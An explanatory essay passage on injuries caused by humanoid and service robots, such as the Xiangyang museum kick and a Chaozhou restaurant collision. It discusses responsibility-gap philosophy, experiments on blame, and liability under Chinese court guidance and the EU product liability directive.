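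These percentages are not accident rates, because the researchers deliberately filled their tests with danger. If one household instruction in 10,000 is dangerous and the robot mishandles half of those, it does something harmful once in 20,000 instructions, or about once every three years at 20 instructions a day. If only one instruction in a million is dangerous, that happens about once every 300 years. Nobody has measured which of these frequencies is more realistic.

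### Reasons to expect safer robots

Engineers are working on most of these problems. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most of the work was on physical safety, including sensors that help avoid collisions, bodies that give way on contact, and control methods that cope with broken parts and falls. Some of this work has reached products. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that Google's model for robots halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear.

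That would have prevented several of the injuries at shows if it had worked every time. It is less useful for a care robot, which has to be close to someone to help them out of bed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, also tells customers not to use it in health care or in other safety-critical settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Companies write such terms partly to protect themselves, so the restriction is only modest evidence of how well the model works.

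Making robots lighter is a more dependable improvement because it helps even when the software fails. A toppling robot releases energy roughly in proportion to its weight times its height. By that measure, the average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey would release about ten times as much energy as Disney's much smaller two-legged robot. A small robot can still hurt a child's eye or trip someone on the stairs, but it is much less likely to crush anyone.

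Robots may also prevent injuries. Jindal and colleagues cite 62 million injuries in the United States in 2023, or almost one for every five people. More than half of preventable deaths usually happen at home, where falls, poisoning and burns are among the main causes. At the higher of the two invented rates above, a home robot would injure someone once in 2,000 years of service. If it prevented just one in a hundred of its owner's injuries, it would prevent more than three times as many as it caused. But a bruise is much less serious than a broken hip, and none of the studies described here has tested whether a home robot prevents that many injuries.

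Driverless cars are the best example of a robot that seems to reduce injuries in public. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had analysed more than 270 million miles of its own driving up to June. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is the company's own analysis, but it covers far more operation than anyone has recorded for indoor robots. Winfield and colleagues count self-driving cars as social robots, so the result is some evidence against a general expectation of more accidents. It does not refute their forecast, because they compared social robots with factory robots rather than with people.

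The comparison is relevant to indoor robots because it shows that a machine with learned software can work among untrained people and hurt fewer of them than humans do in the same job. But unlike a humanoid, a taxi follows lanes and traffic rules, never needs to touch a pedestrian, and does not fall over when it stops. Waymo also runs its own fleet, whereas anyone with 99,000 yuan can buy a humanoid and operate it by remote control.

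The biggest difference between driverless taxis and social robots is what they replace. A driverless taxi mostly replaces a human driver, who would have caused some crashes, so more taxis can mean fewer injuries in total. A humanoid that kick-boxes in a shopping mall usually replaces nobody, so the injuries it causes add to the total. Restaurant robots are somewhere in between. They replace waiters, who also trip and spill soup on people, but nobody can tell whether the robots make diners safer until someone counts how often waiters do this.

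## Why is it hard to say who is responsible, and whom do people blame?

On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten in Xiangyang, China, took some of its children to the city's science museum, where they stood in a circle around a humanoid robot made by Unitree. The robot took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun round, and its foot hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth. Her mother, Ms Wang, who has watched the museum's recordings, says the girl was standing still. One of the girl's front teeth came out at once and another soon afterwards, and two more milk teeth fell out during treatment because the kick had damaged her gum. Her lip needed three stitches, and by August 2026 she had had five laser treatments for the scar.

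The accident drew wide attention after 23 August 2026, when Ziniu News (紫牛新闻) published *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*. By then the family had spent nine months negotiating with the museum, the kindergarten and Anda Chuangzhan (安达创展), which runs the museum under contract. The contractor had offered 20,000 yuan on top of the medical costs, but called it humanitarian aid rather than compensation. The parents refused the offer. They put their past and future costs at more than 420,000 yuan, but had lowered their demand to 150,000. Four days after the article appeared, the contractor said that it had reached a settlement and would not disclose the terms, according to Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026). Local officials said that the parents were satisfied. Nobody has publicly explained in any detail how the robot came to be kicking so close to a group of small children.

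### What each party knew and could have changed

The controller had the most direct influence on the kick. He was a full-time employee of the contractor, stationed at the museum. A museum manager, Ms Xiao, told Ziniu News that the controller had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. He could presumably see the children, and he could have kept the robot away from them or not started the kick. But he has given no public account, and nobody has released a record of which buttons he pressed and when. Ziniu News also reports that the robot's range of movement suddenly widened. He could have given a wrong command, or the robot could have done something he did not expect.

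It is unclear whether the controller was a trainee. China Newsweek reported that he was still in training, which would count heavily against whoever let him steer a kicking robot among five-year-olds. But in the original interview, Ms Xiao said the robot was at a "training and rehearsal" stage and this was not a scheduled public show. Local officials later said much the same, adding that the exhibit had not yet opened. If they are right, any inexperience on his part matters less than the decision to let kindergarten children stand around a machine that was not ready for the public. The rehearsal explanation is a little odd, because the mother says the purpose of the trip was to watch the robot. The family asked for the controller's qualifications, his training records, the operating log and an investigation report, and received none of them.

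The contractor employed the controller and, according to the museum, had agreed to be primarily responsible for safety on site. It could have trained him better, put up a fence, banned kicks near visitors, or limited the force and range of the robot's movements. Zhou Di, an engineer whom Hu interviewed, said that many shows skip such limits for the sake of spectacle. The contractor knew that children visit a science museum, but it is unknown whether it had written any rules for a visit like this one. Its staff told reporters that the company builds and operates museums, that robot exhibitions are not its business, and that the robot was a Unitree. When a reporter asked whether anyone had modified the robot, the contractor answered only that it provides operating services. The omission matters because museums often buy Unitree robots and have them reprogrammed for shows, according to China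 Newsweek. An unnamed integrator may have reprogrammed the one in Xiangyang.

The museum could decide whether to have a kicking robot at all, and who could go near it. Two months before the accident, its director invited the public in a promotional video to come and dance with robots. Ms Xiao pointed out that the museum had rented those robots and bought the one in the accident later. That difference would matter for tracing a technical fault, but the video is still decent evidence that the museum expected visitors and robots to mix, so it had reason to expect children to get close to one. A month after the accident, the museum announced the official opening of its humanoid exhibit, and the shows were still running in late August 2026. The museum has promised a full review of safety risks, but there is no public record of what it changed before the official opening.

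Unitree knew about this kind of danger in general. Its disclaimer for its robot dogs tells customers not to use them among children or in dense crowds, and says the company will not cover losses if misoperation there hurts someone. *Disclaimer and Safety Instructions*, a distributor's undated safety sheet for Unitree's humanoids, similarly tells users not to operate the robot near children, to keep at least a metre away, and to accept full responsibility for the consequences. There is no evidence that anyone in Xiangyang received either document.

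The advice is also hard to follow. The sheet lists entertainment among the robot's intended uses, yet children make up much of the audience at robot shows. A metre is also too little if the robot walks. With 30-centimetre steps and a leg that reaches 60 centimetres, for example, two steps and a kick put the foot 1.2 metres from where the robot started. Unitree could have given the robot software that blocks kicks when someone is in reach, or a way to stop a kick halfway. It may have done so, and someone may have switched the protection off. Nobody has published the robot's model, software version or sensor data, or said whether the kick was a movement that Unitree supplied.

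The last party is the kindergarten, which chose the outing and whose teachers could have moved the children back. But the teachers may not have known that the robot could kick, let alone that it was in rehearsal, and a teacher might reasonably assume that a museum has worked out where visitors can safely stand. Two teachers stayed with the girl throughout her first day of treatment. The kindergarten has taken no public position on its responsibility, and its head did not answer Ziniu News's calls.

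### Many hands

At least four parties could each have prevented the injury, and several have pointed to someone else. The museum points to the contractor's employee and the contract, while the contractor refers questions about the cause back to the museum. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to find one who can fairly be blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to work by Dennis Thompson in 1980 and Mark Bovens in 1998, and point out that bureaucracies and companies had the problem long before AI. Their modern example is a partly automated car, which involves a driver, a manufacturer, a software company, another company that supplies the machine learning, other drivers whose journeys provided the training data, and public agencies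 that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

The phrase covers two difficulties. Sometimes somebody clearly did wrong, but outsiders cannot find out who. In other cases, outsiders know all the facts but find only small failings, none of which seems bad enough to deserve the blame for a child's mouth injury. Xiangyang looks mostly like the first kind, because a log, a contract and an honest interview with the controller would probably settle most of it. But law professor Zheng Fei told People's Daily that the companies usually hold the logs, and a lawyer pointed out to Hu that robot accidents have no equivalent of the traffic police, who examine a crash and issue a finding about each side's responsibility.

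Small failings by several parties can add up to a serious accident, even when each party is being sensible. Suppose that a fence, a well-trained controller and a software limit on kicks would each prevent 80% of accidents like this one, independently of the others. Of 1,000 accidents that would happen with no precautions, 8 still happen with all three. If the contractor saves money on training and relies on the other two precautions, 40 happen, which may look tolerable. But the museum may also leave out the fence because it trusts the controller, and the manufacturer may leave out the software limit because it expects a fence. Then all 1,000 happen, even though each party's saving seemed small.

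One party's blame in such a case need not reduce another's, so the three parties' shares don't have to add up to 100%. If two people each forget to lock a gun cabinet, neither is less careless because the other also forgot. In Xiangyang, showing that the controller was reckless would not make the absence of a fence any more excusable.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) mentions a "problem of many things", in which technologies and people combine in ways that make it harder to identify who is responsible. For example, a robot might kick someone because of a late command, a worn joint and a badly placed sensor, none of which would have caused the kick alone.

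### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines create situations in which there is nobody to hold responsible, even if all the facts are public. For ordinary machines, he thought responsibility follows control. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by providing a manual that sets out what the machine will do. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

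His argument about learning machines then runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, so its manufacturer and its operator cannot predict or control its particular actions.
3. Nobody else has that control either.
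4. So it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

Sony's robot dog Aibo could learn new ways of moving. Matthias imagines an advanced version that adjusts its walk to save battery power, starts galloping because that is more efficient, and runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and the parents did not command it, so Matthias doubts that anyone can justly be held responsible.

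Matthias also thought that such errors are more than design flaws. A machine that uses reinforcement learning tries out actions and adjusts to the results. If it learns while in use, it will also make some of its mistakes while in use, and removing the mistakes would mean removing the learning. He considered it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he expected the responsibility gap to widen. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) presents this as a dilemma between accepting machines that do things nobody is responsible for and giving up their benefits.

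### Does responsibility need control over the particular act?

The demand for control is much less plausible once we distinguish a particular event from a kind of event. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 robot dogs that can invent new ways of walking, and its tests suggest that one in 10,000 will hurt a child each year. It can predict about ten injured children a year, though not which dogs will injure which children. If it sells the dogs anyway, without a speed limit or a warning, not knowing who would be hurt or when is a poor excuse.

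Lima and colleagues cite several philosophers who argue, roughly, that someone who chooses to deploy a system they neither understand nor control is responsible because of that choice, even if they could not control what the system did afterwards. Matthias partly anticipated this argument in a footnote, where he allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without properly advertising their dangers. But he treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer design to choose. The lack of a safer design might excuse the manufacturer of something people badly need, but it does not excuse the organiser of a martial-arts show, who can have the robot do something safer, such as waving.

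The objection does not completely close the responsibility gap. A manufacturer might test the robot dog thoroughly, fit a speed limit, warn buyers and publish the remaining risk, and a child might still be hurt. The manufacturer chose to sell the dog, but it is not obvious that it did anything wrong. Matthias would call this a gap. Others would say it was an accident, and that the lack of a guilty person is no more mysterious than in a bicycle accident. I think the second description is better when the precautions were adequate, although it then depends heavily on what counts as adequate.

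*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* gives a version of Matthias's argument in which people are responsible for an AI's actions if, and only if, they can sufficiently control and predict it. The weak point is the word "sufficiently," because how much control and prediction is enough probably depends on what is at stake. A controller who is 99% sure where a robot's limbs will go may know enough to let it wave from a stage, but not enough to let it swing a leg beside a toddler. The paper also notes that many ethicists resist the idea of blameless AI accidents because it seems to leave victims with no moral right to compensation. That does not necessarily follow, since a society can decide to compensate people for injuries that were nobody's fault.

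### Do the makers really lack control?

Many learning robots do not fit Matthias's description because they finish learning before they are sold or used. Disney's two-legged robots, for example, perform with policies trained in simulation. A manufacturer can test a fixed policy for as long as it likes, but it cannot test in advance a new walk that a robot dog teaches itself in a customer's home.

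Even when a robot's policy is fixed, its manufacturer can only partly foresee its behavior. Matthias pointed out that engineers cannot read off what a neural network has learned and can only try inputs and watch the outputs. They cannot try every situation. So the manufacturer has a good idea of how the robot usually behaves but a poor idea of how it behaves in unusual conditions. This partial foresight seems to support partial responsibility, along with a duty to keep the robot out of untested conditions.

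In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), the philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that robots such as self-driving cars and military robots typically act in collaboration with humans and under their supervision, not on their own. People set the goals, watch the performance, and can stop or update the machine. On this view, to decide who is responsible we should look to the person supervising the robot, much as we would look to an officer whose subordinate had followed orders.

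Nyholm's approach works well for a robot in a show, where somebody starts the routine and is supposed to be watching. It works less well when the supervisor has little real control. In the Linyi accident, the robot reportedly could not stop mid-routine, so the controller supervised the start and could then only watch. Nyholm's approach would rightly direct attention to the people who decided on a routine that nobody could interrupt, but there may be several of them, which brings back the problem of many hands.

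### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects the conclusion that there is a gap. He thinks the argument for it assumes too narrow an idea of responsibility. We hold people responsible by judging their character, asking for their reasons, and imposing consequences on them, and one of these practices may fail in a given case while the others still work. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarises his position as saying that there is no gap to bridge once the concepts are clear, and lists four other works that challenge or deny the gap. One of them, by Christian List, suggests that AI systems might themselves bear responsibility, as organisations do.

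Tigard is right that one can demand reasons from a manufacturer that had no control over a particular kick, but some of what people want after an accident is more specific. A parent may want to know who did this to her daughter, and an explanation of the company's testing policy does not answer that question. Comparing robots with organisations also helps less than it first appears to, because a performing robot lacks the money and the people acting on its behalf that allow a company to pay, apologise and change its rules.

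Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise both "fatalists" such as Matthias, who treat the gap as unavoidable, and "deflationists", who dismiss it. They argue that there are at least four gaps, with different causes. The culpability gap, which Matthias described, arises when nobody can fairly be blamed. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why a program reached its diagnosis. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies, often because a private supplier did the work. An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when the people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it.

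Applying these categories to two kinds of robot shows how little of the problem depends on learning.

| Gap | Robot that performs a fixed kick on command | Robot whose behaviour comes from learning |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Can arise from many hands, but somebody usually knew that the leg would swing | More likely, because people may not have foreseen the movement |
| Moral accountability | The controller can say why he pressed the button, if he is willing | The controller may honestly not know why the robot moved as it did |
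| Public accountability | Arises when a public institution leaves the robot to a contractor | The same, with more of the relevant knowledge held by specialist firms |
| Active responsibility | Arises when everyone assumes that somebody else has arranged the fence | The same, with the added temptation to trust the robot to avoid people |

From the public facts, Xiangyang fits the left-hand column better. The museum had put a company in charge of the whole building, and the company's staff referred reporters back to the museum when they asked what caused the accident. This is a fairly old-fashioned public accountability gap. The missing fence suggests an active responsibility gap, which could also have arisen if the museum had been running a carousel instead of a robot.

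A robot can combine human control with learned behaviour. An operator may press "kick" while a learned policy works out how to move the legs without falling over. If the foot swings ten centimetres wider than in rehearsal, learning may explain the extra distance, but not why a child was standing close enough for it to matter.

A remote-controlled robot can also create a responsibility gap, even if it does not learn. Matthias's own article describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss, because the technician had too little control. A robot that cannot stop in the middle of a routine also responds late to commands, though the delay is much shorter. But physics makes the delay on Mars unavoidable, whereas nobody had to put the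 robot in Linyi on a stage beside children.

### The moral crumple zone

People usually blame someone while philosophers are still debating whom it would be fair to blame. A former employee of a robot-rental firm told Hu that when he heard about the Xiangyang incident, he first thought human error had caused it. The museum blamed the controller's mistake, while newspaper headlines named Unitree. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes the robot kicking the girl and does not mention a controller.

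Some of these reactions fit a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the firms behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Winfield and colleagues write that such people "take on the blame for errors or accidents not entirely in their control".

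One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, leaving a surprised crew to fly the aircraft at night. One pilot pulled the nose up, the wings lost lift, and the aircraft fell for several minutes while the crew failed to work out what was happening. The stall warning made things worse because it went silent when the measured speed became too low for the computer to treat as valid, and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

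Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' serious mistakes, but Elish argues that automation had helped create the conditions for them. Pilots who let the autopilot do nearly all the flying get little practice flying by hand, and then have to do it when something goes wrong. Blaming only the crew leaves out the people who designed this division of work.

Whether the controller in Xiangyang is in a moral crumple zone depends on how much control he had. If he started a kick with children in front of him, he had a good deal of control, and it is fair to blame him. If the robot moved farther than it had in rehearsal, or would not stop, the term fits much better. Even if he misjudged the distance, as the museum says, designers can expect that kind of error. A survey of factory accidents that Winfield and colleagues quote lists typical human failings around robots, including judging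 distances and clearances poorly and overestimating short distances. A safety arrangement that relies on one employee to estimate a metre by eye while steering will eventually fail. One can think both that he was careless and that somebody else chose to rely on his never being careless.

Elish's cases show that this pattern exists, but not how common it is, because she selected them to explain an idea. There must also be accidents in which the opposite happens, and a person who made a bad decision blames "a malfunction". Experiments are a better way to find out whether people tend to blame the person or the machine.

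### Experiments on blame

Peter Kahn and colleagues, in *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), studied people whom a robot had harmed, though only financially. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, and at the end played a game for a $20 prize. Robovie got the score wrong and denied them the money. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine.

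With 40 students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. Researchers were operating Robovie from out of sight, as they often do in such experiments, so most of the students partly blamed a machine for something people had arranged.

How much people blame a robot seems to depend heavily on how independent they believe it is. In *Attributing Blame to Robots* (2021), Caleb Furlough and colleagues gave people written stories in which a human and a robot worked together and failed, and asked them to divide the blame between the human, the robot and the surroundings. Humans generally received the most. The robot received almost as much as the human when the story described it as autonomous, but almost as little as the surroundings when the story described it as non-autonomous. If this carries over to real accidents, people will blame the operator of a remote-controlled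 robot less when a news report calls the robot "autonomous". Press reports of the Urumqi kick disagreed about whether the robot was autonomous or remote-controlled.

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people assign blame when a human and a machine share control of a car. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and the researchers varied which was human and which was a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers worried that the public would therefore underreact to faults in automated cars.

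This is the best experimental support for Elish's idea, but it supports only part of it. People blamed the machine less when a human had also made a mistake, but they did not blame a human who had done nothing wrong. A company that wants to protect its product can therefore benefit from finding a mistake by the controller, and after most accidents it can probably find one.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon system that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the system morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. This seems to be the reverse of Elish's cases, where blame shifted from the machine to the human.

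The findings conflict less than they seem to, because some researchers compared a human's blame with and without a machine involved, while others compared the human's blame with the machine's. As an invented example, suppose that people give a commander 80 points of blame out of 100 when a human subordinate commits a crime, and 60 when an autonomous weapon does it. The commander gets less blame when the machine is involved, as Kneer and Christen found. But if people give the weapon 30 points, the commander still gets twice as much blame as the weapon.

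People seem to recognize that blaming a robot is puzzling. In two studies on legal personhood for robots, with 3,559 participants in all, Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm, while denying that these agents had any mental states. The participants also did not believe that the punishment would deter anyone or give the victims retribution. Perhaps wanting to punish the robot is partly a way of saying that something bad happened and somebody should be held accountable. Danaher has suggested that people who want retribution but have no suitable target could look for a scapegoat, and the robot's controller is an easy target.

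In these experiments, people give machines some blame and give more to machines that seem independent, while an obvious human mistake draws attention away from the machine. I am fairly confident of these tendencies but much less confident about their size, which depends on the story and the available answers. Furlough's participants could choose between a human, a robot and the surroundings. Somebody who thought the employer should have provided better training had no obvious way to say so, and might have given the points to the human or the robot.

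Written stories also remove most of what makes a real accident difficult. The reader is told who made the mistake, which the family in Xiangyang could not find out. The reader has no injured child, no employer to protect and no lawyer advising silence, and can assign 70 points of blame without facing the person who receives them. Kahn's students at least met their robot, but losing $20 is a much smaller harm than losing four teeth. A more realistic test might show several groups the same video of a kick, with captions attributing it to a controller, a malfunction or a missing fence, and include the manufacturer and the venue among the possible answers. It could then give everyone the operating log and measure how many changed their minds.

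## Who has to compensate the injured person?

An injured person can often get compensation without finding out who was to blame. The easiest claim is usually against the business that uses the robot, because the business is easy to identify and has a duty to keep its visitors reasonably safe. To claim against the manufacturer, the injured person must show that the robot was defective, and the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to make such claims easier, but the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

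### Carelessness, defects and premises

A negligence claim concerns someone's careless conduct, and the defendant could be the controller, the integrator, the manufacturer or another customer. Because employers are vicariously liable for their staff, the family in Xiangyang could have claimed against the museum's contractor without suing the man at the controls.

A claim for a defective product depends on the condition of the robot. If a robot leaves the factory with a badly fitted brake and the brake fails, the manufacturer is liable even if its inspectors took reasonable care. This is called strict liability, but the injured person still has to show that the robot was less safe than it should have been. A robot that drives into a window because somebody pressed the wrong key is not defective for that reason alone, just as a kitchen knife is not defective merely because it cuts someone.

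Restaurants, museums and shopping centres also have a duty to take reasonable precautions for the people they let in. An injured person who claims breach of this duty usually has to prove carelessness too, but most of the evidence is about the place, such as a missing fence or a narrow aisle, so they don't have to explain the robot's software. For the kick in Xiangyang, the missing fence would probably have been the strongest argument against the museum, since it was obvious to anybody in the room.

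One accident can support all three claims, though the injured person can't collect the full loss more than once.

### The delivery robot in Chaozhou

In March 2024, a delivery robot knocked over a child under four who was running about in a restaurant in Chaozhou, in southern China. The fall cut the child above the left eye. According to People's Daily, the restaurant paid part of the medical costs and did not charge for the meal, but the restaurant and the family could not agree on the rest.

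The family sued in the Xiangqiao District People's Court for a little over 10,000 yuan. They argued that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection around the robot. The restaurant asked the court to dismiss the claim. It said its staff had told the mother several times to watch her child and had gone with the family to the hospital.

The court ordered the restaurant to bear 50% of the loss. It found that the restaurant had not proved that it met its duty to keep customers safe, and that the child's guardian had also been careless.

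This was a premises case, and the ruling depended on the restaurant's precautions, so the court did not have to decide whether a delivery robot should detect a running toddler and stop in time. The family might also have had a claim against the manufacturer, but an expert examination of the robot could easily have cost more than the 10,000 yuan at stake. Small claims like this one are unlikely to produce much information about whether a robot is defective.

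The restaurant's trouble was partly a lack of proof, because a spoken warning leaves no record, unlike a sign, a marked route or a training register. Xie Zefen, the judge in the case, later advised businesses to put up clear warnings, plan robots' routes sensibly, maintain the machines, train staff and point out the routes to customers. The advice about routes would have helped this child most, since the child was too young to read a sign.

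A three-year-old cannot really be at fault, so the child lost half the compensation because of an adult's lapse. English courts, by contrast, do not reduce a child's damages because a parent was careless, but they let the defendant claim a contribution from the parent. If the loss were 10,000 and the blame equal, an English restaurant would pay the child 10,000 and could then try to recover 5,000 from the parent. The difference could matter a great deal to a permanently injured child whose family has little money.

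China's Civil Code also requires a third party who causes an accident to pay for the injury. A business that neglected its safety duty bears a supplementary liability, roughly for what the victim cannot recover from the third party. The shop in the Wuhan case might try to rely on this rule, because another child was reportedly steering the robot dog. That argument would be weak if the shop had handed the child the controls.

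The Chaozhou ruling is a useful example but a limited guide to future cases, because it comes from a district court, whose decisions do not bind other Chinese courts.

### China's court opinions of September 2026

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) issued 24 articles of guidance on disputes involving AI, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. The lawyer Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they are a policy document that guides courts in applying existing law, though they have considerable practical authority. They are not legislation, and China has no comprehensive AI law.

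Article 3 makes carelessness the normal test for liability when AI causes harm, unless a law provides otherwise. The Civil Code does so for defective products, and a robot is a product. Article 9 of the opinions confirms that manufacturers and sellers are liable when a defective AI product causes damage. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang (孙昊亮, 2026) explains in *规则转译*, a commentary for the newspaper Legal Daily, that AI in a physical product falls under product liability because it can injure people directly. Generative AI mostly produces information, so its providers are generally liable only for carelessness.

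A robot controlled by a language model belongs to both categories. Suppose the model runs on its developer's servers and sends a dangerous plan to a robot, which carries it out. On Sun's account, the injured person could probably hold the robot's manufacturer strictly liable, but might have to prove that the model's developer was careless to win a claim against it. No court seems to have ruled on such a case.

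To decide whether a product is defective, courts should consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it. Article 3 gives a similar list for carelessness, including how far the person using the AI could foresee and control the harm. That could help the controller of a robot that cannot stop in the middle of a routine, but not whoever chose the routine.

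Article 17 may matter more to injured people than the rules on fault. A party that cannot obtain evidence for reasons beyond its control can ask the court to collect it, and the court can also act on its own initiative when necessary. Sun adds that if a party holds electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court can presume that the other side's claim is true. If somebody had kept the operating log that the Xiangyang family never received, a judge in a lawsuit could have demanded it and drawn conclusions from a refusal.

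The opinions are more specific about cars. *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (National Business Daily 每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that courts can require manufacturers, sellers or operators to hand over true and complete event records from automated and assisted driving. If a defect in a driver-assistance car and a driver's mistake together cause an injury, the victim can sue both the driver and the manufacturer in the same case. Manufacturers and sellers can also be liable for misleading customers about how automated a car is.

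Humanoid shows raise the same problems. A controller's late command and a robot's failure to detect a child may together cause an injury, and advertisements may suggest that a remote-controlled machine can operate safely by itself. A court could reach similar results for robots under the general rules, but this would be easier if the opinions mentioned robots.

The court was trying to protect injured people without discouraging innovation in a young industry. Zhao reports that concern for innovation was part of the reason it made carelessness the default basis for liability. But *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (People's Court Daily, 人民法院报, 2026) describes a meeting where a participant urged judges to restrain AI companies' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. The conflict is less sharp for robots, because strict liability for defective products applied to them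 anyway.

### The EU directive, step by step

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability directive for products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. This date applies to each individual robot, so a robot that a restaurant bought in 2025 stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2030.

In the earlier example, a diner broke her wrist when she got up from her chair and a robot that was set to pass very close to people detected her too late. Suppose the robot reached the EU market in 2027.

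She must first have suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers. A broken wrist qualifies, and so would damage to private property, such as her glasses. The directive also covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so she could claim for an anxiety disorder if a doctor diagnosed it. A bad fright that soon passes would not be enough, and a lonely person's attachment to a robot usually would not be either, unless it made the person ill. National law determines whether she also gets money for pain and suffering.

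She then has to choose whom to sue. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs inside the robot or on a remote server, so she can claim against the robot's manufacturer, the developer of the detection software, or both. Each would be liable to her for the whole loss. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and if neither exists, a company that warehouses and ships the robot. This is important for humanoids, many of which come from China. Open-source software developed and supplied non-commercially is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a robot is still liable if it makes the robot defective.

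A business counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a robot outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The integrator in this example probably does not qualify, because it chose a setting that the manual permitted. An integrator that replaced a humanoid's walking software for a martial-arts show probably would.

A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the instructions, the reasonably foreseeable uses and the needs of the intended users. In a restaurant, it is easily foreseeable that customers will get up from their chairs. Under the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, foreseeable uses include children's predictable behaviour, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer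 of entertainment robots therefore could not rely on a leaflet telling users to keep the robots away from children.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product left them. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or an update still under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This would answer most of the legal question about Matthias's robot dog, which taught itself to gallop and ran into a child, because the manufacturer could be liable without anyone having to decide whether it was to blame.

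The diner still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as results from tests with people rising from chairs. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is useful when the raw data runs to several million lines of sensor readings.

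If the evidence falls short, several presumptions may help her. The court presumes that the robot was defective if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence that it was ordered to produce,
- the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its connection with the injury, once the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

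How much the "likely" standard helps her depends on the country. In Germany, a judge normally has to be fully convinced of a disputed fact, so the new rule lowers the standard of proof considerably. In Ireland, a claimant already has to show only that something is more likely than not, so the rule can help her much less.

The manufacturer may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although some countries can exclude this defence. It may also argue that the diner was careless, which can reduce her compensation. If the restaurant contributed to the accident, the manufacturer still has to pay the diner the full compensation she is owed, and can then seek a share from the restaurant under national law.

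The directive allows compensation to be reduced if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. A toddler is not responsible for a parent, so a parent's carelessness seems to count as a third party's fault, which would not reduce the compensation. If that reading is right, a child hurt by a defective robot, as in Chaozhou, could recover the full loss from the manufacturer.

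### Claims the directive does not reach

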